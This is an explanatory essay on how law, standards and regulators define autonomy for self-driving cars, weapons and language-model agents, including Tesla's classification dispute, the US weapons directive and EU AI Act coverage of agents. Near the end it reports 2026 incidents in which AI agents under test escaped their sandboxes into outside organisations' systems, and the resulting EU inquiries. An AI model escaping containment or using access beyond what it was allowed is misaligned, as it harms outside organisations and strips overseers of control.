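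SAE deliberately avoids the word "autonomous". Roboticists used it for systems that make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but it gradually became a synonym for "automated". A car that relies on outside data may drive without a person, but it is not self-sufficient, and SAE would call it cooperative. Some people also reserve "autonomous" for level 5, while others apply it to every level. In law, autonomy can mean self-government, but even the most advanced driving system follows algorithms and its users' commands. For a similar reason, ISO reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goals.

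SAE says that no set of tests can conclusively verify a feature's level, a limitation that matters for any law that borrows the levels. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do and what it tells users to do. A level 2 feature therefore stays at level 2 even if the driver stops watching the road, and a level 4 feature stays at level 4 even if a test driver is supervising it.

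### Britain and California count the watcher differently

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses "autonomously" to describe a journey. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be designed or adapted to travel this way and be able to do so safely and legally. The government judges this for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in towns. The section containing the test was not yet in force in June 2026.

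The law firm Slaughter and May concludes that "hands off, eyes on" steering should fail the test. A level 3 feature could pass, because the Act allows for a person who doesn't have to keep watch but must take control when the car signals them to.

California's vehicle code defines autonomous technology as technology with the "capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human operator. The code excludes driver-assistance systems that lack this capability. Under a glossary from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, a car can be in autonomous mode "with or without a human actively supervising".

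The two approaches can therefore give different answers about the same car.

| Situation | SAE level | Autonomous vehicle in California? | Travelling autonomously in the UK sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car steers and brakes while the driver watches | 2 | No | No |
| The same car, but the driver is reading a phone | 2 | No | Apparently yes |
| The car drives itself in a traffic jam while the driver reads, ready to take over | 3 | Yes | Yes |
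| A prototype taxi drives itself while a test driver watches | 4 | Yes | No |
| The taxi drives with nobody watching | 4 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the driver's inattention seems to make an ordinary car autonomous under the UK definition. The car would still fail the self-driving test, because nobody designed it to travel unwatched and it probably can't do so safely. In the fourth row, the test driver's presence affects only how the taxi is travelling at that moment, so the taxi could still pass the self-driving test.

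### Safety inside the definition

The UK act defines autonomous travel separately from its safety test, so a car that drives badly with nobody watching is still travelling autonomously. The EU's Machinery Regulation includes safety in its definition of "autonomous mobile machinery", such as a driverless tractor. This machinery has a mode in which all its essential safety functions are ensured in its area of travel and work "without permanent interaction of an operator".

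bidt objects that a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of those functions was no longer ensured. Suppose a tractor's sensor for detecting people fails and the tractor carries on ploughing. It would be more natural to call the tractor unsafe. Taken literally, the definition also gives the manufacturer of a badly designed tractor an argument that the rules for autonomous machinery don't apply to it. A regulator could answer that the definition describes what the mode is supposed to ensure, so a fault doesn't take the tractor outside it. That is the more sensible reading, but the drafters could have avoided the problem by making safety a duty.

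The word "permanent" also sets a fairly low threshold. A farmer who checks the tractor every half hour interacts with it, but not permanently. The definition also doesn't require learning, so it can cover a tractor with no self-evolving behaviour.

### Tesla and the California regulator

California requires a permit to operate a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads, and companies with permits must file reports. These rules don't cover level 2 features, so the level of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software mattered when the company began trying it out on city streets in 2020.

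Tesla told the DMV that its Full Self-Driving software was at level 2. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports a November 2020 letter in which the company listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including construction zones, emergency vehicles and debris on the road. In December, Tesla added that the software would stay at level 2 even after its full release to customers. According to Carscoops, Tesla's lawyer wrote that neither Full Self-Driving nor Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance package, "is an autonomous system".

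The California DMV (2021) later released its notes of a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021. By then, 824 vehicles were in the trial, 71 of them owned by people who did not work for Tesla, and participants had driven more than 153,000 miles. The DMV asked about public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the cars would reach level 5 by the end of the year. A Tesla engineer replied that this did not match "engineering reality". The engineer said that to move to a higher level, the cars would need to travel one or two million miles for each time a driver had to step in.

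In a follow-up letter that April, the DMV recorded that Tesla considered the feature level 2 and would seek permits before operating anything at level 3 or above on public roads. The DMV urged the company to communicate clearly with customers, because misunderstandings about the technology could have "tragic consequences".

Level 2 was probably the right classification for a feature that could not recognise a construction zone. However, the engineer's explanation doesn't quite fit the SAE scale, because it made the level depend on how reliable the car is, whereas under SAE the level follows from the design. If Tesla was really building a level 4 or 5 feature and using customers as test drivers, the feature should have counted as level 4 or 5 from the start, however often they had to intervene. Musk's statements suggested that Tesla was doing this, Tesla's letters suggested that it wasn't,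 and the DMV's test depended heavily on which of them described the company's intentions.

California's newer rules, in the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, address this difficulty. They define an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at level 3, 4 or 5. To decide whether a vehicle has a feature that qualifies, the DMV can use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media, so it no longer has to take the manufacturer's word. A company could still argue that designing for that goal is not enough, because the definition also requires the vehicle to be able to drive without a person controlling or monitoring it.

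Tesla's classification also caused it trouble in a second case, over advertising. From May 2021, the company's marketing described a system "designed to be able to" make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV filed accusations in November 2023. On 16 December 2025, the department announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* that it had adopted an administrative judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading.

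The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla avoided suspension after it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the company still asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the order in February 2026. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla changed the product's European name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany called the old name misleading.

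Tesla's cars could not drive unsupervised, so the company needed no permit, but it was also not allowed to advertise them as if they could. Because the legal definition was tied to driving, the DMV had a definite standard to compare the advertisements with, which a phrase like "varying levels of autonomy" would not have provided.

The case also shows a weakness in drawing the line at level 3. Level 2 cars are exempt from the permit system because a driver is supposed to be watching, but a driver who trusts the car too much may stop watching. The road is then no safer than if the manufacturer had designed the car to drive alone, and possibly less safe.

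### Selecting and engaging targets

Military definitions concern a different task. The United States Department of Defense governs its own weapons through Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention" from an operator (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the update removed the word "human" before "operator" but otherwise kept the 2012 wording.

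A weapon is therefore autonomous if it picks its own target, even if a person launches it or watches it and can stop it. A missile that steers itself towards a particular tank that a pilot chose is semi-autonomous. A drone that circles over an area and dives at any radar it detects is autonomous, even if an officer decided when and where to send it. In more familiar terms, Just Security describes a semi-autonomous weapon as roughly one with a "human in the loop" and an operator-supervised weapon as one with a "human on the loop".

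The definition does not ban autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and commentators often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to mines, unarmed drones or systems for cyberspace operations. A mine can wait for months and explode without anyone's approval, so its exclusion suggests that the directive's scope does not depend only on whether a weapon works without a person.

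The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), a bill now before Congress, would put similar rules into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it in June 2026. Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers any weapon that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage targets" without a human operator intervening or communicating with it.

The bill has "or" where the directive has "and". If a court read this literally, the missile that steers itself towards the pilot's chosen tank would count as autonomous, because it engages a target without further intervention. So would a weapon that only identifies possible targets and waits for an officer to choose. Yet the bill lists identifying potential targets among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that engage only what a person has already selected. Many weapons would therefore fit both definitions.

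The overlap does limited harm, because the bill's main design requirements apply to both kinds of weapon if they use AI in decisions about force. One requirement depends on who selected the target, since an unmanned weapon that loses contact with its operators must not select and engage targets that no authorised person had chosen. This would restrict one military advantage of autonomy, which is that a weapon can operate without remote-control signals that, as bidt observes, an enemy can detect.

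Under the bill, selecting a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a person's choice, but selecting "a particular model of tank" does not, because the weapon would then select which tanks to attack. A separate clause bars a weapon from expanding its own permitted targets, area or time of operation without explicit human authorisation. This resembles autonomy in ISO's sense, where a system can change its own goals, but the bill prohibits that behaviour rather than using it to define which weapons the law covers.

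### Definitions that almost no weapon meets

Britain and China have used much more demanding definitions. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine required an autonomous system to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action accordingly. The drone that dives at any radar it detects has no such understanding, so the ministry would have called it automated, no matter how few people were involved in the attack.

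At the UN talks in 2018, China proposed five criteria for a lethal autonomous weapon. It would have to be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to terminate once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five, one with a working stop button falls outside the definition. Armed forces have little reason to want a weapon they cannot stop, so few would build one that meets the criteria.

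Under either definition, a government can truthfully say that it has no autonomous weapons while it develops weapons that select their own targets. It can also support a ban on autonomous weapons without restricting its own programmes. Britain said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, but because of how it defined the term, other countries could learn very little from this.

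In 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised the British definition as "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It said this limited Britain's part in international debates and made a shared definition harder to reach, and it recommended bringing the British definition into line. In 2023, a second Lords committee urged the government, which by then had no operational definition, to adopt one.

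The old British approach has some merit. It kept "autonomous" distinct from "automated", as ISO does, and it avoided grouping decades-old air-defence guns with machines that might reinterpret their orders. A treaty that banned only such machines might also attract more signatures. But the people under attack face much the same danger whether or not the weapon understands its commander's intentions, and a ban limited to weapons nobody wants would not protect them.

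The American definition shows that a government can keep its weapons without adopting a demanding definition of autonomy. It can admit that a weapon is autonomous and still permit it. This approach is more informative because people can then debate which autonomous weapons are acceptable.

### The UN decision of November 2026

Countries have debated these weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to develop new rules within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement left open whether the rules would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate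 on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition for the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The UN expert group's 2025 draft gives negotiators a working definition to start from. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening in those tasks. This is much closer to the American directive than to the British or Chinese texts, since a weapon doesn't need to understand, learn or resist being switched off to qualify. Unlike S. 4697 read literally, the definition excludes systems that only identify targets.

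States that dislike the eventual rules could still try to narrow this definition. Adding a single condition, such as that the weapon cannot be stopped, could exempt most weapons without changing the prohibitions.

### Where the task-bound test stops working

Autonomy is easier to check when a definition names the task than when it refers to "some degree of independence." An inspector can read in a car's manual whether the driver must watch the road, and can see whether anybody is in the driver's seat. Checking is less reliable for weapons, because a drone that waits for an operator to choose a target may look identical to one that chooses its own, and a software update might turn one into the other.

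SAE also grades individual features rather than whole vehicles, which is useful because one car can have level 1 cruise control, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 parking. For levels 1 to 4, SAE considers a description incomplete without the conditions in which the feature works. A regulator could grade other systems the same way. A hospital program might schedule appointments without anyone checking but only suggest diagnoses, and a single grade for the program would not show that difference.

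General-purpose systems are harder to grade because they have no single task: the same assistant might answer letters, write software and pay invoices. Lawmakers could still name certain acts, such as transferring money or deleting records, and require a person's approval for each. These rules would be about as easy to check as the driving rules, but they would cover only the acts lawmakers had thought to name.

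## Whether AI agents are more autonomous or a different kind of system

An *AI agent* is a system, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. An assistant that answers letters, writes software and pays invoices is one example. The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. It describes AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", and researchers disagree about whether an agent is a system with a high level of autonomy or a different kind of system that a scale of levels can't describe.

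### How an agent works

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to order printer toner for less than €80.

1. Software around the language model gives it the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one that searches a supplier's catalogue and one that places orders.
2. The model generates a plan and a request to use a tool. Here it asks to search the catalogue.
3. The software recognises the request and runs the search.
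4. The software adds the result to the text that the model receives. The toner is out of stock.
5. The model generates another request, perhaps to search a second supplier's catalogue. The cycle repeats until the agent places the order, gives up or reaches a limit.

The model only produces text, and the software around it, often called scaffolding or orchestration code, turns some of that text into actions. Between steps 2 and 3, the software can request the office manager's approval or continue without it.

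### The argument that agents differ in degree

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents satisfy every element of the AI Act's definition. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers everything from an agent that needs confirmation for every action to one that needs none. Agents can also influence their environment by sending emails, changing files and making payments. On this view, the Act already applies to agents, and the remaining task is to work out what its duties mean for them.

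The Act regulates models and systems separately. If a small company builds the toner agent on another company's general-purpose model, the model's provider has duties for the model and the small company has duties for the agent. The duties for the agent depend on where it works, what it does and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions may face only transparency rules. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to start with a full list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

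They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It cites earlier work in which a system can be more or less of an agent, depending on how vague a goal it can work from, how complex its actions are and how well it adapts.

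Meeting the definition shows only that the Act covers agents. Spam filters also meet it, and rules that suit them may work poorly for agents.

### The argument that agents differ in kind

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven texts that describe agents or AI in general, and checks them against technical documentation from six developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The texts vary widely in legal weight, from the AI Act and NIST's risk framework to an academic working paper and a bank's press release.

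Osmond and Jego object that a scale of autonomy puts a chatbot and an agent on the same spectrum and distinguishes them only by how much a person is involved. Engineers turn a chatbot into an agent by running the model in a loop and giving it tools, not by removing the person. Osmond and Jego call this a structural change. In their example, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller model in a loop is highly agentic if it can change a database.

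If this is right, regulators applying existing rules may examine the wrong things. A tester can compare a tumour detector's output with a known diagnosis, but the toner agent could reach its goal in many ways that its developer never listed. Osmond and Jego want regulators to look instead at the developer's decisions about which tools an agent may use, what data it can access and how isolated it is from other systems.

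They also argue that the Act has no clear way to assign responsibility when a company builds an agent by running a freely available model in a loop and lets the agent change customer records. They treat the company that made the model as the "provider". A better answer, suggested by Nannini and colleagues' distinction between models and systems, is that the company that built the agent is the provider of that system.

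The loop is also less new than Osmond and Jego suggest. A driverless taxi senses the road, acts and senses the road again. The OECD's picture of an AI system, borrowed from Russell and Norvig, already fits such a machine, so the drafters were thinking of more than programs that make a single prediction. The loop distinguishes agents from chatbots, but some systems the definitions already covered have it too. The range of possible actions is a bigger change, because a taxi can only drive, while an agent that writes and runs its own code can do almost anything software can do.

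### One loop, with or without approval

If autonomy were purely a matter of architecture, changing how often a person approves an agent's actions would not change its autonomy. AutoGen, a free software framework for building agents, has a setting for exactly this. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, describe its three values:

- With "always", the agent asks for human input after every step.
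- With "terminate", it carries on until a person tells it to stop.
- With "never", it doesn't wait for human input once it has started.

The same toner agent, with the same loop and tools, could therefore consult the office manager at every step or not at all, and its independence from people would change greatly. This supports the idea that autonomy is a scale. Osmond and Jego come close to accepting this, because they describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the resulting action. Their proposed definition of an agent requires "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree.

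However, a scale of independence leaves out how much damage a system can do. A spam filter and an agent with access to a company's bank account might both run all night with nobody watching, which makes them equally independent, but the agent can do far more damage. Osmond and Jego are right that the amount of human involvement doesn't reveal this difference.

An inspector who finds a person "in the loop" might overestimate how much that person controls. Cihon and colleagues point out that even when the approval setting is "always", an agent may continue after a delay if its developer has set up an automatic reply. One part of a system can also talk to the user while several others work without any human input.

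### Measuring autonomy from code

Cihon and colleagues proposed a way to measure an agent's independence and potential impact without running it. They inspect its orchestration code and rate its autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions the agent can take and how far its environment restricts it. The other three concern oversight: whether its parts interact in fixed, limited or open-ended ways, whether it consults a person, and whether people can see what it is doing.

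Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. They gave eight the highest level for actions, usually because the agents could run arbitrary code. Seven received the highest level for environment, and seven never consulted the user. None received the highest level for observability, which is for applications that keep no logs.

Two of the applications show why a single grade would be difficult to assign:

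| Attribute | GPT-Academic | AutoTx |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Higher | Middle |
| Environment | Higher | Middle |
| Interactions between parts | Higher | Middle |
| Consulting a person | Lower: always consults | Higher: never consults |
| Observability | Middle | Middle |

GPT-Academic can do more, but AutoTx acts without asking for approval. If autonomy means only independence, AutoTx is more autonomous. A regulator worried about damage might be more concerned about GPT-Academic, especially if its users tend to approve whatever it suggests. The method doesn't combine the five scores, so it doesn't rank the two systems overall.

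The researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most on how the system's parts interact (0.67) and whether it consults a person (0.65), but much less on which actions it can take (0.30). Developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings don't always show everything an agent can do. This is a serious weakness because an agent's possible actions are a large part of what a scale of independence misses.

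Code inspection also can't detect behaviour that appears only when an agent runs. The sample was small and came from one framework, so the results are weak evidence about agents in general. Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that defaults matter. One exception was the application Composio, which consistently let agents run code outside the protected environment that AutoGen provides by default.

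### Scales that grade different things

Others grade agents on scales of four or five levels. *Defining AI Agents* collects several, which differ in what an evaluator has to observe. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, adapted from the SAE driving levels, depends on how many tasks the agent can do by itself. Morris and colleagues grade the role the AI plays, from a tool to a fully autonomous agent. Feng and colleagues grade the role left for the user, from an operator to an observer who can read the logs but can't intervene. The OECD's four levels depend on whether a person has to approve an action, can stop it or has no part in it.

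Consider two imaginary agents. The first is a very capable programmer that asks for approval before running each command. The second does nothing except file invoices, and never asks anybody. An evaluator could reasonably grade them like this:

| Scale | Programming agent that always asks | Invoice agent that never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (1 to 5) | Up to 4, for what it could do alone | 1, because it does a single task |
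| Morris and colleagues (1 to 5) | About 4, because it leads the work | Unclear: 1 for a mundane task or 5 for working alone |
| Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | 1, because it does nothing without approval | About 5, because the user only observes |
| OECD (none, low, medium or high) | Low | High |

The programming agent is more autonomous on the first scale but less autonomous on the third and fourth. Feng and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that developers can design an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They would therefore not accept a performance test as a measure of autonomy.

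The choice of scale has legal consequences because Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to match a system's level of autonomy but does not specify a scale. A company that wanted to provide less oversight could rate its programming agent on Feng and colleagues' scale and argue that the agent is barely autonomous because it needs constant approval. A scale based on capability would rule out that argument, but its ratings would also not reflect real safeguards.

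Soder and colleagues instead designed their five-level scale to decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. They take the UK's law on automated vehicles as their model. They would leave liability largely with the user at levels 1 and 2, begin shifting it to developers at levels 3 and 4, and place more of it on developers and providers at level 5, because users have less control over more autonomous agents.

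Suppose the toner agent has a setting like AutoGen's and asks for approval by default, but the office manager turns approval off and the agent orders 400 cartridges. The agent was acting very autonomously, but only because the user had given up control, and it would be odd if that reduced the user's liability. A fairer scale would measure how much control the developer made available, much as SAE grades a car by its design rather than by whether the driver is paying attention.

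### How official bodies describe agents

Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI in major laws or treaties as of March 2026. Public bodies have instead described agents in reports and guidance. These bodies include the OECD, NIST, the European Commission, the governments of Singapore and the Australian state of New South Wales, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Most of them use "autonomy" to mean independence from people, but some add other meanings.

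| Body | What it says | Meaning of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, February 2026 | Sorts agentic systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact | Independence, as a matter of degree |
| NIST and two US security agencies, 2026 | Agents act autonomously "in service of a specified goal" | Independence, with the goal already given |
| European Commission, 2025 | Agentic AI can "set goals, plan, and execute tasks with minimal human intervention" | Independence, and possibly goal-changing |
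| EDPS | Agents work without step-by-step instructions and might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data" | Independence, and possibly goal-changing |
| New South Wales, 2025 | An agent acts with little or no human input and "adapts continuously through learning" | Independence and learning |
| Singapore, 2020 | Some AI systems have "full control without the option of human override" | Independence, at its extreme |

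Singapore's 2020 wording describes AI systems in general and predates today's language-model agents. The OECD's approach fits the view that agents differ from other AI systems in degree. According to Nannini and colleagues, the OECD's 2026 paper relates the features of agents to its existing definition of an AI system, so it doesn't treat agents as outside that definition.

The Commission's phrase "set goals" could mean that agents choose their own purposes. But it may mean only that they set sub-goals, because the Commission's report also describes agents that each perform a subtask needed to reach a goal. The report is not guidance on the AI Act, and the Act's official help desk has called its own regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary".

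The Commission and the EDPS both use "agentic AI" only for several agents working together. Osmond and Jego object that a single model with tools can do just as much damage. They have the better argument, because a rule limited to groups of agents would cover several chatbots that only exchange messages but exclude the toner agent, even if it could empty the company's bank account.

The EDPS's warning about new uses of personal data is easier to defend, because an agent can find a new use for data without changing its goal. If the toner agent can read staff emails, it might search them to estimate how much people print, though nobody sent them for that purpose. Osmond and Jego say the warning treats software like an employee who can reconsider their own mandate, and Nannini and colleagues dismiss systems that modify their own goals as "science fiction", but the toner agent would still be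 trying to order toner.

The New South Wales description raises the question of what counts as learning. Most agents use a frozen model, as Osmond and Jego explain, and their "memory" is stored text that the software adds to the model's input. If the toner agent records that one supplier is often out of stock, it may try another first next time, although the model's parameters haven't changed. Osmond and Jego say this isn't learning, but Nannini and colleagues count it as adaptiveness under the AI Act. The Act covers the agent in either case because adaptiveness is optional, but a law that required learning would have to specify whether this kind of memory counts.

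### When coverage depends on something else

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies got out of their test environments and into the computer systems of outside organisations. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. So far it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

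The public dispute over these cases is about whether the AI Act covers testing, not whether the agents were autonomous enough to fall under it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers say that the Act's research exemption excludes testing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

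Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. An agent could therefore be exempt during testing and covered after release, even if its autonomy stays the same. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a test counts as real-world testing if the company meant to keep the agent in a closed environment and failed.

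*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds it unclear exactly which activities before deployment are exempt. It also sets out arguments that using a system inside the company that built it can count as deployment. If so, a company might lose the exemption before selling anything, for example once its engineers start using an agent in their daily work. Andrš (2026) similarly argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public.

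The Commission may also have a case that doesn't depend on treating the tests as deployment. Constantin notes that the Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to assess what harm the models could do and make it less likely. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is easier to make if the company already sells the model, because its duties for that model have begun. It is harder to make for an unreleased model, because the exemption covers models as well as systems.

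Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report its incident but might not require companies to report future ones. Legal experts also question how far the EU's powers extend, although the EU says its rules are sufficient, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

According to Constantin, one of the first questions in the AI Office's requests for information was whether developers' models run in environments the models cannot break out of. Officials are therefore already using the Act to ask about sandboxing, which means isolating a program from other systems. This weakens Osmond and Jego's claim that current rules are "structurally incapable" of governing the mechanisms that make agents autonomous, among which they include sandboxing. However, if the research exemption applies, officials may be unable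 to penalise a company whose sandbox fails during a test.

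## How the same systems fare under each definition

Five imaginary systems make the differences between the definitions easier to see:

- A benefits office runs a program that stops a payment whenever a claimant's recorded income passes a limit. Nobody checks the result.
- A lender uses a credit scorecard. Analysts set its income bands and other cut-offs by hand, and a logistic regression fixed the points. Software refuses everyone below a certain total.
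- An employer uses a tool, trained on past hiring decisions, that ranks CVs. A recruiter approves the list of people to interview.
- A speech recogniser turns dictation into text and adapts to its user's voice.
- An agent built on a language model books trips and buys supplies within a budget, without asking for approval at each step.

The entries below apply each text to these systems, though a court could read any of the texts differently. "Yes" and "no" mark the better reading, and "disputed" means both readings are reasonable. The ISO column shows whether the system is autonomous, because ISO/IEC define an AI system separately. Article 22 of the GDPR represents automated-decision laws in general.

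| System | OECD | EU AI Act | Section 238(g) | 2020 US definition | Autonomous in the ISO sense | Automated-decision law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit program | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Hand-built scorecard | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CV-ranking tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Speech recogniser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Buying agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |

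### Why the entries differ

The benefit program's results vary the most across the definitions. It passes the AI Act's autonomy test because it runs without anyone's help, but it fails the inference test because it only follows a rule that people wrote. It is also a poor fit for section 238(g), because comparing two numbers takes no human-like thinking. The White House budget office excludes software that follows only human-defined rules. The OECD accepts handwritten rules as one way to build AI and draws no clear line between AI and other software, so its definition doesn't settle whether the program counts, though most people would say a single comparison is not AI.

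The 2020 US definition is unclear for a different reason. Its first sentence defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. The benefit program fits this sentence because stopping a payment is a decision. In the second sentence, Congress wrote that AI systems turn what they perceive into models and "use model inference to formulate options". The program has no model, so whether it is AI depends on whether the second sentence sets a requirement or only describes how such systems usually work. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" raises the same question, although the US definition does not mention autonomy.

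The scorecard is disputed only under the AI Act, because the European Commission's guidelines can be read as excluding logistic regression. The American definitions have no such exclusion. Section 238(g), as Dalton reproduces it, covers techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", and judging whether somebody will repay a loan is a cognitive task.

The speech recogniser is the easiest case. The OECD lists speech recognition among the applications its definition typically covers, and the European Commission gives it as an example of a system that learns from unlabelled data. The 2020 US definition does not mention "content", but a transcript is a prediction of which words the user said. The recogniser is also the clearest example of adaptiveness among the five, since the same recording may produce a different transcript after a month of use. This adaptiveness changes none of its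 entries, and it does not make the recogniser autonomous in the ISO sense, because the system only gets better at its existing task.

The agent's ISO entry is disputed because the agent forms sub-goals that nobody gave it, such as finding a cheaper airport. These are probably just steps in a plan. But an agent that accepts almost any lawful errand has such a wide domain of use that it is hard to tell when the agent has left that domain.

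Under the automated-decision law, the order of the systems is almost reversed. The benefit program is the simplest system, but it is covered because it makes decisions about a person without human involvement. The most capable system, the agent, is not covered because it decides about flights and paper. It could be covered if it also chose which freelancers to hire.

### Which systems would owe duties

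Most of these definitions impose no obligations on a company whose system meets them. The OECD's definition and the ISO vocabulary are voluntary, and the 2020 US definition imposes no duties by itself. Section 238(g) matters mainly to federal agencies. An agency that used the CV tool would have to list it in its inventory and probably have to treat it as high-impact.

Under the AI Act, only the CV tool will clearly be subject to heavy duties, which start in December 2027. Because the tool profiles people, the recruiter's approval cannot exempt it. The same duties will apply to the scorecard if it counts as an AI system, since credit scoring is also a high-risk use.

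Almost no duties apply to the speech recogniser beyond its supplier's duty to support staff members' understanding of AI. Much the same is true of the agent, but its maker must also ensure that people who deal with it directly know it is AI, and the company that built the underlying model has separate duties. Public benefits are also on the high-risk list, but the list doesn't apply to the benefit program because the program doesn't meet the definition of an AI system.

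The benefits office and the lender owe duties under Article 22. The office needs a law that authorises its automatic decisions, while the lender can also rely on a contract or consent if it gives refused applicants the required safeguards.

So the most independent of the five systems is subject to fewer legal requirements than a hiring tool, even though a recruiter approves every list the tool produces. That is defensible, because a bad hiring tool can keep people from getting jobs, while a bad travel booking usually costs the agent's owner money. It is less defensible if the agent can also empty a bank account or delete a customer database, since neither act is on the high-risk list.

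### What happens if the word is deleted

One way to see how much autonomy contributes to a definition is to remove it and fill in the table again.

Removing the autonomy wording would change none of the 20 entries in the columns for the OECD's definition, the AI Act, section 238(g) and the 2020 definition. In the OECD's definition, autonomy is only a descriptor. The AI Act makes it a condition, but all five systems meet it, and the benefit program would still fail the inference condition. Under section 238(g), working unsupervised in unpredictable circumstances is enough to qualify. The agent could qualify that way, but it also qualifies as software that plans and acts to achieve goals. The 2020 definition has no autonomy wording.

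Five systems are a small sample, and a rare case such as the self-closing flood barrier could give a different result under section 238(g).

The wording matters a great deal in the other two columns. Deleting the definition of autonomy would remove the ISO column entirely, since it contains nothing else. If lawmakers deleted "solely" from Article 22, the CV tool's entry would change from "disputed" to "yes", because the ranking clearly contributes to the decision.

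### Capability, use and the people who count

Some of the tests concern what a system can do or was designed to do. ISO's entry depends on what a system is capable of. The AI Act covers systems "designed to operate" with some independence, so an employer cannot take the CV tool out of the Act by having a recruiter watch it more closely. Article 22 concerns what happened to a particular person, so the same tool can fall under it at one employer but not at another. Section 238(g) combines an oversight test based on how a system is used with a learning test based on what it can do.

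The AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to the system's objectives, while its high-risk list refers to intended purposes. The European Commission treats objectives as internal to the system, whereas the intended purpose includes the setting the provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about documents accurately and the intended purpose of helping one department with certain tasks. Two CV tools with identical software would get the same entry in the table, but if one were intended for recruitment and the other only for sorting retired employees' records in an archive, only the first tool's maker would owe the duties for recruitment.

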